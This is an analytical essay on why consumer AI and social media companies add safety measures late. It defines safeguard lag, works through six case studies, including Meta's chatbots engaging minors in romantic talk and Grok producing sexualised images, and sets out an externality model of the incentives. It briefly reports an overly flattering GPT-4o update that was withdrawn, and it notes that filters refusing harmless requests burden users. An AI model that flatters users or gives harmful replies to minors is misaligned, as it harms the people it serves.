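# Why consumer AI safety tends to be reactive and what changes that

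## What trust and safety teams do, and what makes safety reactive

Trust and safety teams work to prevent, find and handle harm to the users of an online service. Social media companies built the largest of these teams to deal with harassment, fraud, child sexual exploitation and other ways people harm one another online. Companies that make consumer AI (chatbots, companion apps, image generators and other AI products that the public uses directly) now face many of the same problems and some new ones. In both industries, safeguards have often arrived only after a harm made the news. Sometimes the company didn't know about the danger, but in other cases its own staff had documented it months earlier, so the delay needs a different explanation.

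### What the teams do

*Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, describes the subject of trust and safety as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. Computer security, by contrast, deals with attacks such as database break-ins, which make a system do something its engineers never intended. When an adult uses a messaging app to groom a child, the app stores and delivers the messages exactly as designed, so there is no software fault to patch.

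Policy staff write the rules on what users may post or do. Engineers and analysts build software that detects violations and estimate how common each kind of abuse is. Reviewers, many employed by outside contractors, judge what users report and what the software flags. Other staff advise product designers, ideally before a new feature launches. Larger companies also have investigators who trace networks of abusers and lawyers who answer police requests.

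Stamos and colleagues show how these jobs fit together with a fictional app that is about to add short videos. The product manager logs the project in an internal tracker, which triggers a safety review. The reviewers realise that abusers could use the videos to advertise exploited children, and that the company's existing tools could not detect this. Staff write new guidelines, train thousands of reviewers and start building detection software, knowing that they lack the time to make it good. The chief executive has tied the launch to a call with investors, so the feature goes out before the safety teams feel ready. A reviewer later notices a suspicious pattern, an investigator uncovers a trafficking operation, and the company tightens its rules. The textbook presents this as an example of the process working well, even though the staff foresaw the main risk and the company launched without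 an adequate defence against it.

### How the work became a profession

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a trust and safety team, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Site owners deleted bad posts and blocked troublemakers as they saw fit. The auction site eBay was among the first to use the term "trust and safety", by 1999. Its founder, Pierre Omidyar, had hoped that buyers and sellers would police one another. As the start-up became a public multinational, it moved towards chief executive Meg Whitman's vision of a marketplace that the company regulated. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, traces this change to commercial pressure.

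The first trust and safety teams mostly handled fraud, scams, phishing and spam, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. Many grew out of customer support and kept its measures of success, such as how quickly staff answered a complaint and how often the customer wrote back. Stamos and colleagues consider these the wrong measures for safety work because they leave out how much harassment or hate speech is on the product. These measures also tend to make a team reactive, since people complain only after something has gone wrong. Other teams began in legal departments, after a 1998 US copyright law required companies to set up procedures for handling material that might infringe copyright.

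Social media multiplied the number of posts that someone had to judge. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors judging them. The field gained a professional association in 2020, an academic journal in 2021 and an annual conference in 2022, but companies have since cut many of their trust and safety teams.

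Start-ups still tend to build moderation from scratch. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 people who work on content moderation in companies and civil society. One participant had seen at least two start-ups that moderated almost nothing until somebody with a personal contact at the company complained. The participants were largely Western and highly educated, and Blackwell recruited partly through her own network, so their accounts are better evidence of how this happens than of how often.

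### Reactive safety, proactive safety and the lag

Safety is reactive when a company adds a safeguard after a harm has occurred and become known outside the company. It is proactive when the company adds one before launch, or acts on an internal warning before public harm forces it to. *Safety by Design*, a set of principles from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, makes much the same distinction between retrofitting safeguards and anticipating harms.

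Companies often use "proactive" in a weaker sense. One of Blackwell's participants observed that in the industry it tends to mean removing something before anyone reports it, and compared real prevention to preventive medicine. A filter that deletes posts before users report them is proactive in this weaker sense, but it is still a reactive safeguard if the company built it in response to a scandal.

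Stamos and colleagues recall that trust and safety teams at first only wrote policies and answered reports, then built software to find abuse, and have more recently begun to change features before release to prevent it. One method is red teaming, in which staff use a product as an abuser would to find its weak points. Stamos and colleagues attribute much of this shift to notorious incidents, including killings and suicides broadcast live on Facebook.

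Safeguard lag puts a number on the delay. It is the time between the first documented internal warning of a harm and the safeguard that addresses it. Take an invented company with a chatbot already on the market:

| Date | Event | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | A tester's memo records that the chatbot gives crash diets to users who have told it they have an eating disorder | 0 |
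| 20 April | A user follows one of these diets and ends up in hospital | 76 |
| 9 September | A newspaper reports the case | 218 |
| 30 September | The company adds a filter that stops such replies | 239 |

The safeguard lag is 239 days, and only 21 of them fall after the newspaper story. This suggests that building the filter was not the main obstacle, unless engineers had started work before the story ran. A filter in March would have spared the patient, and even one in May, though too late for that, would have been proactive under the definition above because no outside pressure had forced it.

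Medicine has a comparable measure. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of the world literature, found a median of six years between the first reported adverse reaction to a drug and its first withdrawal from a market, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. These figures are not a benchmark for software, because they count from an injury, while safeguard lag counts from a warning. Another of the review's findings may apply better to software. When harm was reported sooner after launch, withdrawal did not follow any faster.

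Ranking companies by this lag would favor those that don't look for problems. A company that never tests its product has no memo on file, so it has no lag to count, while a company that tests carefully and records what it finds can look worse. Outsiders also seldom see internal warnings unless a lawsuit or a leak exposes them. The lag is most useful for examining what a particular company did with what it knew.

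### Three kinds of late safeguard

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for a disaster that an organisation should have seen coming. *Predictable surprises*, ISTARI's summary of their *Harvard Business Review* article, lists three steps for avoiding one: recognise the threat, make it a priority, and mobilise the resources to stop it. A company can fail at any of these steps, and a newspaper report of a missing safeguard would look the same in each case.

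Suppose first that nobody at the chatbot company foresaw the harm. The testers tried requests for weapons and racist jokes, but nobody thought to pose as a person with an eating disorder. Such gaps can occur without bad faith. *Side effects may include*, a psychology paper on how people come up with solutions, attributes some neglect of consequences to basic limits of attention, since people focused on one goal overlook other relevant information. The remedy is to look harder, using testers who did not build the product, advice from clinicians, and regular checks on a random sample of conversations from the first day.

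How well companies can anticipate harms is disputed. Howell (2026), in *Is "Safety by Design" Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?*, argues that the makers of a novel product cannot know its harms in advance and discover them along with their users. The first playgrounds, for example, had no safety matting. She is right about truly new harms, for which a quick response is the most anyone can ask. But Stamos and colleagues maintain that almost every online harm in their book predates the internet, and that new companies keep running into problems others first dealt with decades ago. A company may therefore fail to foresee a harm simply because nobody there asked about it.

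Suppose the February memo reached a manager, who guessed that one conversation in a million would go this way and had ten likelier problems to fix. Putting this one off may be sensible, since no company can work on everything at once. It may also be a miscalculation, because at 50 million conversations a day, one in a million is 50 a day. Stamos and colleagues write that Facebook used to plot each kind of abuse by how badly it hurt the victim and how far the product was responsible for it, and they would also weigh prevalence. More testers would not have helped, because a tester had already found the fault. The company needed to measure the rate instead of guessing it, and to set in advance a threshold at which it would reconsider the decision.

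The last possibility is that the company knew about the harm and left it alone. For example, by June it might have counted the dangerous replies and built a working filter, then held the filter back because people used the chatbot less when it was tested. Participants in Blackwell's workshops described leaders who put new products ahead of fixing the risks in existing ones. Better foresight or statistics would not change that outcome, but a shift in who decides or in the consequences of delay might. That shift could come from a launch-blocking test, which a product must pass before release, a legal duty, or the prospect of damages.

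One product can pass through all three conditions as evidence builds up. Once a case is public, a company also has an obvious reason to claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm it knew about. Unlike a press statement, dated internal records can settle whether the company knew.

### How chatbots differ from social media

On a social network, users write the posts and the company's software decides what to show, while a chatbot company's own model writes the words. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two media. A chatbot talks with the user itself, usually one person at a time, and does not connect users to each other. Its developer moderates mostly before the user sees anything, by training the model to refuse certain requests, whereas a social network acts mostly after a post has appeared. An AI company therefore has more control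 over what reaches the user. It also has a weaker claim to be only a go-between, which matters under Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

Anyone who sees an abusive public post can report it, and so can the recipient of a private message. In a chatbot conversation, the only person present is the user, who may be the one coming to harm and may value the conversation highly. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of 24 people who turned to AI for emotional support, 17 said they did so partly because they felt safer from judgement and from unwanted sharing of what they disclosed. The sample is small and includes only people who had already chosen AI, so it cannot show how common this motive is. Still, people who confide in a chatbot because no one else is listening are unlikely to report a conversation, and they have good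 reason to object if company staff read it. The company does keep a record of the conversation, but evidence of a harm may stay with the company alone until a family or a journalist obtains a transcript.

Much of what social media companies learned about preparation also applies to chatbots, including red teaming and measuring harm from the start. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams to recommend putting specialists in child development and mental health inside the teams that build AI products, so that they help shape the design as well as test the result. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* warns that a safe model does not guarantee a safe product, which was less of a concern for social media companies. The same model may power both a homework helper and a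 romantic companion, and the companion can do harm that general tests of the model would not reveal.

Methods that work on material already in circulation, such as user reports and matching against known material, carry over less well to generative AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) describes how child safety teams rely on digital fingerprints of previously identified images, which new images can evade. A generative model produces new text or pictures every time. Removal also helps less, because deleting a post stops others from seeing it, but a chatbot's user has already read the reply. Preventing another such reply means changing a model or filter that also shapes harmless answers to other users.

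Appel concludes that, for regulation, AI and social media differ mostly in degree. Vykhrest calls the potential harm from AI qualitatively different, because AI systems generate content and act, whereas social media amplified what users made. Appel's view holds up well for preparation before launch, but it seems too optimistic about finding harm afterwards, since user reports, the field's oldest source of warning, may never come.

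### Default protections and user tools

Safeguards also differ in whom they reach. A default protection is on from the start. For example, the eSafety Commissioner recommends that accounts open with the strictest privacy settings. A user tool, such as a button for muting another account, works only if a user or parent finds it and turns it on.

Defaults also restrict people who face no danger. Howell objects that asking every user to prove their age burdens an adult majority for the sake of a minority who are children. Optional tools avoid that burden, but they depend on somebody knowing that there is a problem. A parent who doesn't know that a child confides in a chatbot will not look for its parental controls. In the invented case, a filter on every account would end the lag on 30 September, while an optional setting that one household in ten switched on would leave the other nine as exposed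 as they were in February.

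## When safeguards arrived and what set them off

Six cases, four from social media and two from consumer AI, are documented well enough to show what happened just before a company acted. In each case, someone had pointed out the danger earlier, from about five months to more than five years before the company acted. Some of these warnings came from outsiders, so the gaps in the table are only a rough guide to the safeguard lag.

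| Harm | Earliest known warning | Main publicity | Response | Pressure just before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement against the Rohingya on Facebook | November 2012 | March 2018 | 2018 | UN investigators, activists, Congress |
| Disturbing videos of and for children on YouTube | May 2015 | November 2017 | November and December 2017 | Press, then advertisers |
| Trade in domestic workers on Facebook and Instagram | 2018 | 2019 | 2019 | Apple |
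| Instagram's effects on teenagers | 2019 | September 2021 | September 2021 (children's app shelved); September 2024 (Teen Accounts) | Whistleblower, press and Senate; later, proposed laws |
| Romantic and sexual talk between Meta's chatbots and minors | January 2024 (a related risk) | August 2025 | August 2025 (rules); January 2026 (access) | A reporter's questions; later, inquiries and a coming trial |
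| Sexualised images made with Grok | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | Press and governments |

### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook became popular in Myanmar in 2011 and 2012, just as Buddhist nationalists were stirring up fear of the country's Muslims. *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022) presents the accounts of activists who dealt with the company from the start. In November 2012 Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of the digital rights group MIDO, raised the spread of hate speech with Facebook policy executives at a conference in Baku, and again in Bali a year later. The company never answered the emails that followed. At the end of 2013 the journalist Aela Callan reached a vice-president at headquarters and warned him of possible genocide, and he put her in touch with a team that worked on bullying.

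By the end of 2014 that team had built a way for people to report posts in Burmese. But in May of that year Facebook had only one reviewer who could read the reports, and it had only four by the election of November 2015, when 7.5 million people in Myanmar were using the site. Meanwhile, a false story about a rape had set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Facebook's staff repeatedly told the activists that users lacked digital literacy and didn't report enough. The activists continued to reply that organised groups with a political agenda were behind the problem, and that translated rules and awareness videos would not stop them.

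When violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, escalated in August 2017, Facebook still had no working software to detect hate speech in Burmese and relied on the activists to report posts one at a time. More than 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. In March 2018, UN investigators found that Facebook had helped spread the hatred that fuelled the violence (Newton, *One easy thing Facebook should do in Myanmar*, 2018).

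Facebook did not start to act against the groups themselves until 2018. It banned military officials and the nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha, and took down networks of disguised accounts. That November, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) acknowledged on the company's behalf that before 2018 it had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Reuters investigation had concluded in August that Facebook failed to act promptly on numerous warnings from groups in the country.

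The cost of reviewers may explain part of the delay, but it can't explain all of it, because the activists say Facebook also passed over fixes as small as changing one word in the reporting form. They give the company some credit for its later steps, including hiring people who knew Myanmar and imposing a ban that helped check Ma Ba Tha. In 2022, though, most of the leading figures in the anti-Rohingya campaign were still on Facebook, and publishers of disinformation disclosed that over 90% of their views came from its recommendations.

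### YouTube and its advertisers

On 19 May 2015 two advocacy groups told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Google was deceiving parents about YouTube Kids, an app it marketed as safe for children under five. The Center for Digital Democracy's announcement, *Advocates Charge Google with Deceiving Parents about Content on YouTube Kids*, described the app as rife with unsuitable videos. BBC News' *YouTube Kids app draws complaints about content* (2015) reported that some contained explicit sexual language or jokes about paedophilia. YouTube replied that it would remove any inappropriate video that people flagged, which meant relying on families to report videos they had already seen.

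YouTube's first clean-up of 2017 came before most of the departing advertisers left, though people often remember it as coming afterward. Early in the week of 20 November, BuzzFeed described a large and popular body of videos showing children in threatening situations. That Wednesday, YouTube announced five measures (CBS News, *YouTube outlines "approach to protect families" following criticism*). Wright (2017), in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, reported that the company had closed more than 50 channels and removed thousands of videos. It would also turn off all comments on a video of a child once it found sexual or predatory ones there.

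A day or two later The Times of London reported that big brands' advertisements were running beside such videos, some with comments from hundreds of paedophiles. Mars, Adidas and Diageo suspended their advertising, as Morris reports in *Major Advertisers Flee YouTube Over Videos Exploiting Children* (2017). By 29 November YouTube had removed more than 150,000 videos, according to WBUR's *YouTube Removes Accounts, More Than 150,000 Videos Over Child Exploitation Concerns* (2017). In December YouTube's chief executive, Wojcicki, set a goal in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* of having over 10,000 people across Google work on content that might break its rules. She also promised stricter criteria for which videos could carry advertisements. Streaming Media's *YouTube Will Grow Video Moderation Team to Over 10000 in 2018* pointed out that she did not say how many people were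 already doing this work, so outsiders could not tell how many people the goal would add.

The press seems to have set off the response and advertisers to have made it bigger. The jump from thousands of removals to 150,000 might partly reflect work already under way. YouTube's managers also had good reason to expect a boycott, because they had been through one earlier that year over advertisements on terrorist videos (Axios, *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018*, 2017).

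Advertisers want narrower safeguards than parents do. Under a June 2017 rule, YouTube had already removed advertisements from three million videos in which family entertainment characters behaved violently or offensively. Removing advertisements spares advertisers embarrassment, but children can still watch the videos.

The clean-up did not solve the problem. Hamilton's *Big Brands Pull Plug on YouTube Over Paedophilia Fears* reports that volunteer moderators complained in 2017 that the system for reporting sexualised comments on children's videos had not worked properly for over a year. In February 2019 a video blogger showed that predators were still using the comments. Disney, Nestlé and Epic Games withdrew their advertising, as Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri report in *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim* (2019). This time YouTube pre-emptively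 turned comments off on tens of millions of videos, according to KQED. Critics called the measure heavy-handed and worried about its effect on innocent video makers, a usual drawback of default protections.

### Apple's threat over the trade in domestic workers

Apple has more power over Facebook than any single advertiser has, because it controls the store from which iPhone users get their apps. It used that power in 2019 over the sale of maids' services on Facebook and Instagram. Recruiters in the Middle East were advertising maids, many of them from Africa and Asia, whose employers might lock them up, withhold their pay or sell them on. Facebook knew about the problem. Its staff had studied domestic servitude on the platform throughout 2018 and the first half of 2019, according to an internal memo quoted by AppleInsider.

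The BBC's Arabic service then exposed the trade, and Apple threatened to remove both apps from its store. Facebook's engineers soon found and removed more than 1,000 accounts. A week later the company described its measures to Apple, which dropped the threat, according to 700WLW (2021). Facebook's staff had spent a year and a half studying how the trade worked, so the company could probably have done much of this earlier.

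The effect was limited. Facebook acknowledged in its own documents that it had been "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity". In October 2021, a search for the Arabic word for maids still brought up photographs of women with their ages and prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple threatened to ban Facebook over concerns it facilitated buying, trading maids* (2021). Facebook replied that it prohibited human exploitation and had fought trafficking for many years. It also pointed to the kafala system, under which a migrant worker's right to stay in a country depends on the employer. Facebook cannot abolish that system, which is a real cause of the abuse, but the system does not affect whether the company removes an advertisement.

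### Frances Haugen's documents

The public learned of Apple's threat two years later, from papers that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. The papers drew more attention for what they revealed about teenagers. In 2019 and 2020 Facebook's analysts had studied how teenagers used Instagram and concluded that its features could combine into a "perfect storm" of social pressure, body image problems and depression. Senators read out these findings at a hearing on 30 September 2021, the record of which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Two of them had asked Facebook that August whether its research had ever found such harm, and the company had answered that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much.

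Instagram shelved its plan for a children's version of the app in the week of the hearing. The decision came quickly, in the same month as the Wall Street Journal's first articles on the papers. It also required little of the company, since no child was using the product yet, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, still called the project a good idea.

The larger change for teenagers already on Instagram took three years. In September 2024 Meta, formerly Facebook, introduced Teen Accounts, which limit by default who can contact a teenager and what the teenager sees. By then Congress was considering child safety bills, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that critics described the launch as an attempt to slow them. Haugen probably contributed to the change, though it would be hard to credit her alone. She had no power to penalize Facebook herself, but the documents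 she disclosed showed legislators what the company had known and when.

How well Teen Accounts work is in dispute. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an advocacy essay published by After Babel, cites a 2025 test by a former Meta engineer and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy. They tried 47 of the safety features and judged 64% of them easy to get around or no longer available. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a reply to the lawsuits against the company, reports that teenagers placed in these accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. Both claims can be true, since a protection that a determined teenager can evade may still help other teenagers.

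### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta had been through all of this by the time it put a chatbot into its apps in April 2024, and its staff had also raised objections. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18, according to The Western Journal, a partisan site relaying the Guardian's reporting. That is a different danger from a chatbot flirting with a child, but other documents concern minors directly. Safety staff warned that the company's AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use them, Reuters reported from documents in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. An employee also wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for a way for parents to turn the feature off and that the AI group's leaders had resisted,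 according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta accuses the state of selecting documents to create a false impression.

Outsiders also gave warnings. The Wall Street Journal began testing the chatbot in January 2025 and found that it took part in sexual role play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the tests manipulative but later restricted such role play for minors' accounts, according to the Tech Transparency Project. In April, the group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory about the chatbot's dangers to children, Common Dreams reported that summer.

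In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules, which Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved, allowed chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta cut those passages after Reuters sent its questions and before the story ran, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. A Meta spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and confirmed that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about.

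Changing what a chatbot does takes longer than cutting a passage from its rules, which takes minutes. The spokesman conceded that Meta had enforced its existing ban on such conversations inconsistently, so a correct rulebook would not have been enough. Still, publishing the rules might have brought the objections sooner. The public policy for Meta's chatbot runs to just over three pages, as Carozza and Nossel observe in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), so parents could not know what the longer document allowed.

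The bigger changes came under political pressure. In August, Senator Hawley (2025) announced a Senate investigation in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* and demanded every version of the rules. Senator Markey repeated an earlier request that Meta keep minors off its chatbots entirely. On 17 October, in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised tools that would let parents switch off their children's chats with AI characters or see what topics came up. On 23 January 2026, before those tools had arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide, which made the protection a default instead of a tool for parents to use.

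Meta said it had paused teens' access because it was building a better version of the characters. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) notes that the company was also about to face trial in New Mexico and was under investigation by the FTC and the Texas attorney general. Character.AI, a competitor, had ended open-ended chats for minors two months earlier while facing lawsuits. The timing alone doesn't prove that legal pressure motivated Meta, but the company had earlier refused staff requests for more limited measures.

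Meta has remained under pressure since then and has kept announcing safeguards. In July 2026 it said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). In October it let parents see the topics of their children's chats in its separate AI app, but not the conversations themselves, as Hutchinson reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

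### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, can edit photographs that people post there. From late December 2025, users asked it in public replies to edit pictures of women to show them undressed or in bikinis, and some of the pictures showed children. xAI should have expected this, because reporters had found in August 2025 that its video tool would produce topless clips of a celebrity.

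On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app remained free. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reporters who tested the separate app in the following weeks could still get sexualised images. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps.

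Safeguards for Grok took about three weeks to arrive, while Meta's chatbots went on talking with minors for much longer. One likely reason is that Grok posted its pictures in public replies, where anyone could see them, including the women in them, while the children's chats were private.

### What each kind of pressure can do

Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, write that scandals forced social media companies to take safety more seriously. The cases support this claim and suggest that journalists deserve some of the credit that usually goes to business partners. Apple made its threat after the BBC's report, and Mars and Adidas left YouTube after an article in The Times. None of these companies discovered the problem itself, so a harm that no reporter has found may never lead to commercial pressure.

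Companies seem to add safeguards faster when whoever is pressuring them can take away more at once. Apple could cut Facebook off from new iPhone users with one decision, whereas each advertiser controls only its own budget and matters most when others follow. A newspaper can damage only a company's reputation, yet Meta rewrote its rules before the story appeared. Whistleblowers take longer to get results because reporters, legislators or courts have to act on their evidence before it harms the company.

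Those who pressure a company also tend to get what they asked for and little else. After questions from Reuters, Meta removed the passages on romance with children but left others in place. YouTube's advertisers got stricter rules about where their ads would run. Apple was satisfied once it heard what Facebook was doing about the maids. This is a serious weakness because reporters and advertisers see only examples of a problem, and the company alone can measure its full extent.

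Many of the quick fixes were also one-off clean-ups. Deleting a thousand accounts doesn't change the product, so sellers can open new ones once nobody is watching. A ban on an organisation, a reviewer who reads Burmese or a comment section that stays closed still has an effect after reporters have moved on. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but outsiders would do well to ask for lasting changes while they have a company's attention.

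### Whether paid AI products escape advertisers

Advertisers could pressure YouTube because their names appeared next to the videos. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions has no customers whose names appear beside its product. Its subscribers can complain and cancel, and public complaints helped make OpenAI withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. But subscribers can object only to faults they encounter themselves, and they will probably never hear about one that harms a few isolated people.

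Subscriptions can also work against safety. X first responded to the Grok images by limiting the tool to paying subscribers. This may have reduced the number of images and made abusers easier to identify, but it also made a dangerous feature part of what subscribers paid for.

Paid products largely avoid pressure from advertisers, but other companies can still put pressure on them. Most people reach these products through Apple's and Google's app stores, and in January 2026 three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok. Advertising is also coming to chatbots, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026. Advertisers will still have less influence there than they had on YouTube. A reporter could open a disturbing video and photograph the advertisement beside it, but an advertisement in a private chat won't embarrass the advertiser unless the user shares a screenshot.

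### The safeguards that made no news

Harms that a company prevents rarely make the news, so six famous failures can't show how often companies fail. If a company received a hundred internal warnings, dealt quietly with 95 and neglected five that ended up in the newspapers, anyone relying on the newspapers would conclude that it always waits for a scandal.

Meta makes a version of this argument, and in *Beyond the Headlines* it gives a list of protections that it describes as incomplete:

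- in 2017, suicide prevention tools;
- in 2020, faster help for people who search for content about suicide or self-injury;
- in 2021, limits on adults starting private chats with teenagers they aren't connected to, and private accounts by default for new Instagram users under 16 in the US;
- in 2023, prompts for teenagers to take time away from its apps, and daily limits they can set;
- in 2024, Teen Accounts.

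The company adds that some of its protections could hurt engagement and growth, and that it introduced them anyway.

Companies sometimes add safeguards before a scandal. At least two safeguards in the record came before the scandal that might seem to have prompted them. Instagram limited messages from adults in March 2021, six months before Haugen's papers became news. In June 2017, YouTube barred advertisements on violent videos with children's characters, five months before the BuzzFeed story.

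Both followed earlier warnings or pressure, though. According to the court filing that After Babel describes, in 2019 Meta's researchers recommended protecting teenagers from unwanted sexual messages, so the limit on adults was proactive but about two years late. YouTube wrote its rule after the year's first advertiser boycott, and the rule dealt more with advertisements than with children. The suicide prevention tools of 2017 are also a doubtful example of proactive safety, since Stamos and colleagues include live-streamed suicides among the incidents that they say pushed the industry towards prevention.

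The record omits failures as well as successes. If a chatbot harms someone who tells nobody, and the company adds no safeguard, the case goes unrecorded, just as a prevented harm does. Outsiders cannot tell whether more failures or more successes are missing, and many failures in private conversations could be.

The objection therefore rules out any claim about how often companies wait, but it does much less to weaken the evidence from individual cases. Facebook knew about the trade well before Apple's threat and removed a thousand accounts within days of it, which is true even if it quietly fixed many other problems that year. Measuring how often companies wait would require a complete log of a company's internal warnings, with the date and outcome of each. Court discovery comes closest, but the lawyers choose which documents to quote, just as Meta chose which protections to list.

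## Why prevention pays the company less than it pays society

Apple's threat to remove Facebook's apps over the trade in domestic workers gave Facebook something to lose, though the harm to the workers had not changed. Economists call a harm an "externality" when it falls on people other than those who make the decision. When a company keeps the revenue from a risky feature and other people suffer most of the harm, waiting to act can be profitable even if the company believes every warning.

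### A safeguard that pays only after the scandal

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company C, including engineers' time and any revenue lost because people use the product less. Without the safeguard, a harm worth H in money occurs with probability p. The company bears a share s of that harm through fines, damages and lost customers, and victims and others bear the rest. Society gains from the safeguard if p × H exceeds C, but the company gains only if s × p × H exceeds C.

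Let the safeguard cost $10 million and the harm come to $500 million, with the company bearing a tenth of it:

| | Before the scandal (p = 0.1) | After the scandal (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $10 million | $10 million |
| Society's expected loss without it | $50 million | $500 million |
| Company's expected loss without it | $5 million | $50 million |
| Does the safeguard pay the company? | No | Yes |

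On average, doing nothing before a scandal saves the company $5 million and leaves society as a whole $40 million worse off. If the harm occurs and a scandal shows that it is certain to continue, p rises to 1 and the same safeguard saves the company five times what it costs. A scandal may well raise s too, by bringing in regulators and lawyers, but the company's decision would change even if s stayed the same.

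With these numbers, society should want the safeguard once the probability of harm passes 2%, but the company gains from it only above 20%. If a tester's memo raised the estimate from 1% to 15%, the safeguard would become worthwhile for society but not for a company that counted only its own losses. The company would act on that estimate if s were larger, for example if it had to bear more than a fifth of the harm. Liability is meant to work this way, while regulation can penalise a missing safeguard before anyone is harmed.

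The calculation is crude because it puts a price on injuries and deaths and assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. It also uses the same C for the company and for society, although the company's can be higher or lower. A company that blocks a fraudulent advertisement loses revenue, but almost nobody else does except the fraudster. A filter that refuses harmless requests burdens users in ways that may never appear in the company's accounts. Nobody knows p in advance, and a company can keep its own estimate low by not testing.

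The company may also misjudge s. Two lawyers won $25 billion at a corporate deception trial against Meta, according to Law360's *How A Cigar Box And An Expert On Lying Cost Meta $25B*, and few companies would have budgeted for that. The calculation also omits the fact that some managers will pay for a safeguard because they think it is right.

### Harm that customers don't punish

Part of s comes from customers who leave, but they can't easily leave a social network because their friends are on it. Schneier on Security's *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* argues that the harder it is to switch to a competitor, the worse a company can treat its users.

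People may keep using a product they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used real payments to measure how more than 1,000 American college students valued four weeks without an app. Active users wanted an average of $55 to give up their own TikTok accounts while everyone else stayed, and $47 for Instagram. The researchers then offered to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university if the team could recruit two-thirds of the students there. The same users would have paid an average of $24 for this on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

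A general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the result, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, students placed a positive value on the apps' existence. But the participants were volunteers, and about half of those who began the surveys declined to take part, so the amounts may not hold for other users. The study also measured the harm of being left out, not the injuries that safety teams deal with. Even so, a company that judged harm by how many people quit would have wrongly concluded that these students were satisfied.

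Other victims were never customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. A woman whose photograph Grok undressed may never have had an account. Pollution is a better-studied case of harm to outsiders. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier study of how companies' share prices respond to news of a violation. Prices fell, but on average the companies suffered no significant loss beyond their legal costs, and newer data gave the same result. If harm to bystanders online works similarly, the company's losses will consist mostly of what the law imposes. Chatbots often harm their own users, who might react more strongly, but only if they hear about the harm.

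*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that generative AI inherits the incentives of social media, which put engagement and revenue ahead of public welfare. It suggests, among other remedies, changing liability shields such as Section 230. The argument relies on business models that reward engagement, but a company that sells subscriptions also has too little reason to prevent harms that fall on others.

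### Meta's sums on scam advertisements

Outsiders seldom see companies weigh a safeguard against a penalty. Internal Meta documents come close to showing this. Reuters described them in late 2025, in articles collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements. According to another, from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam advertisements with higher legal risk, and this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. The same document indicates that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more closely.

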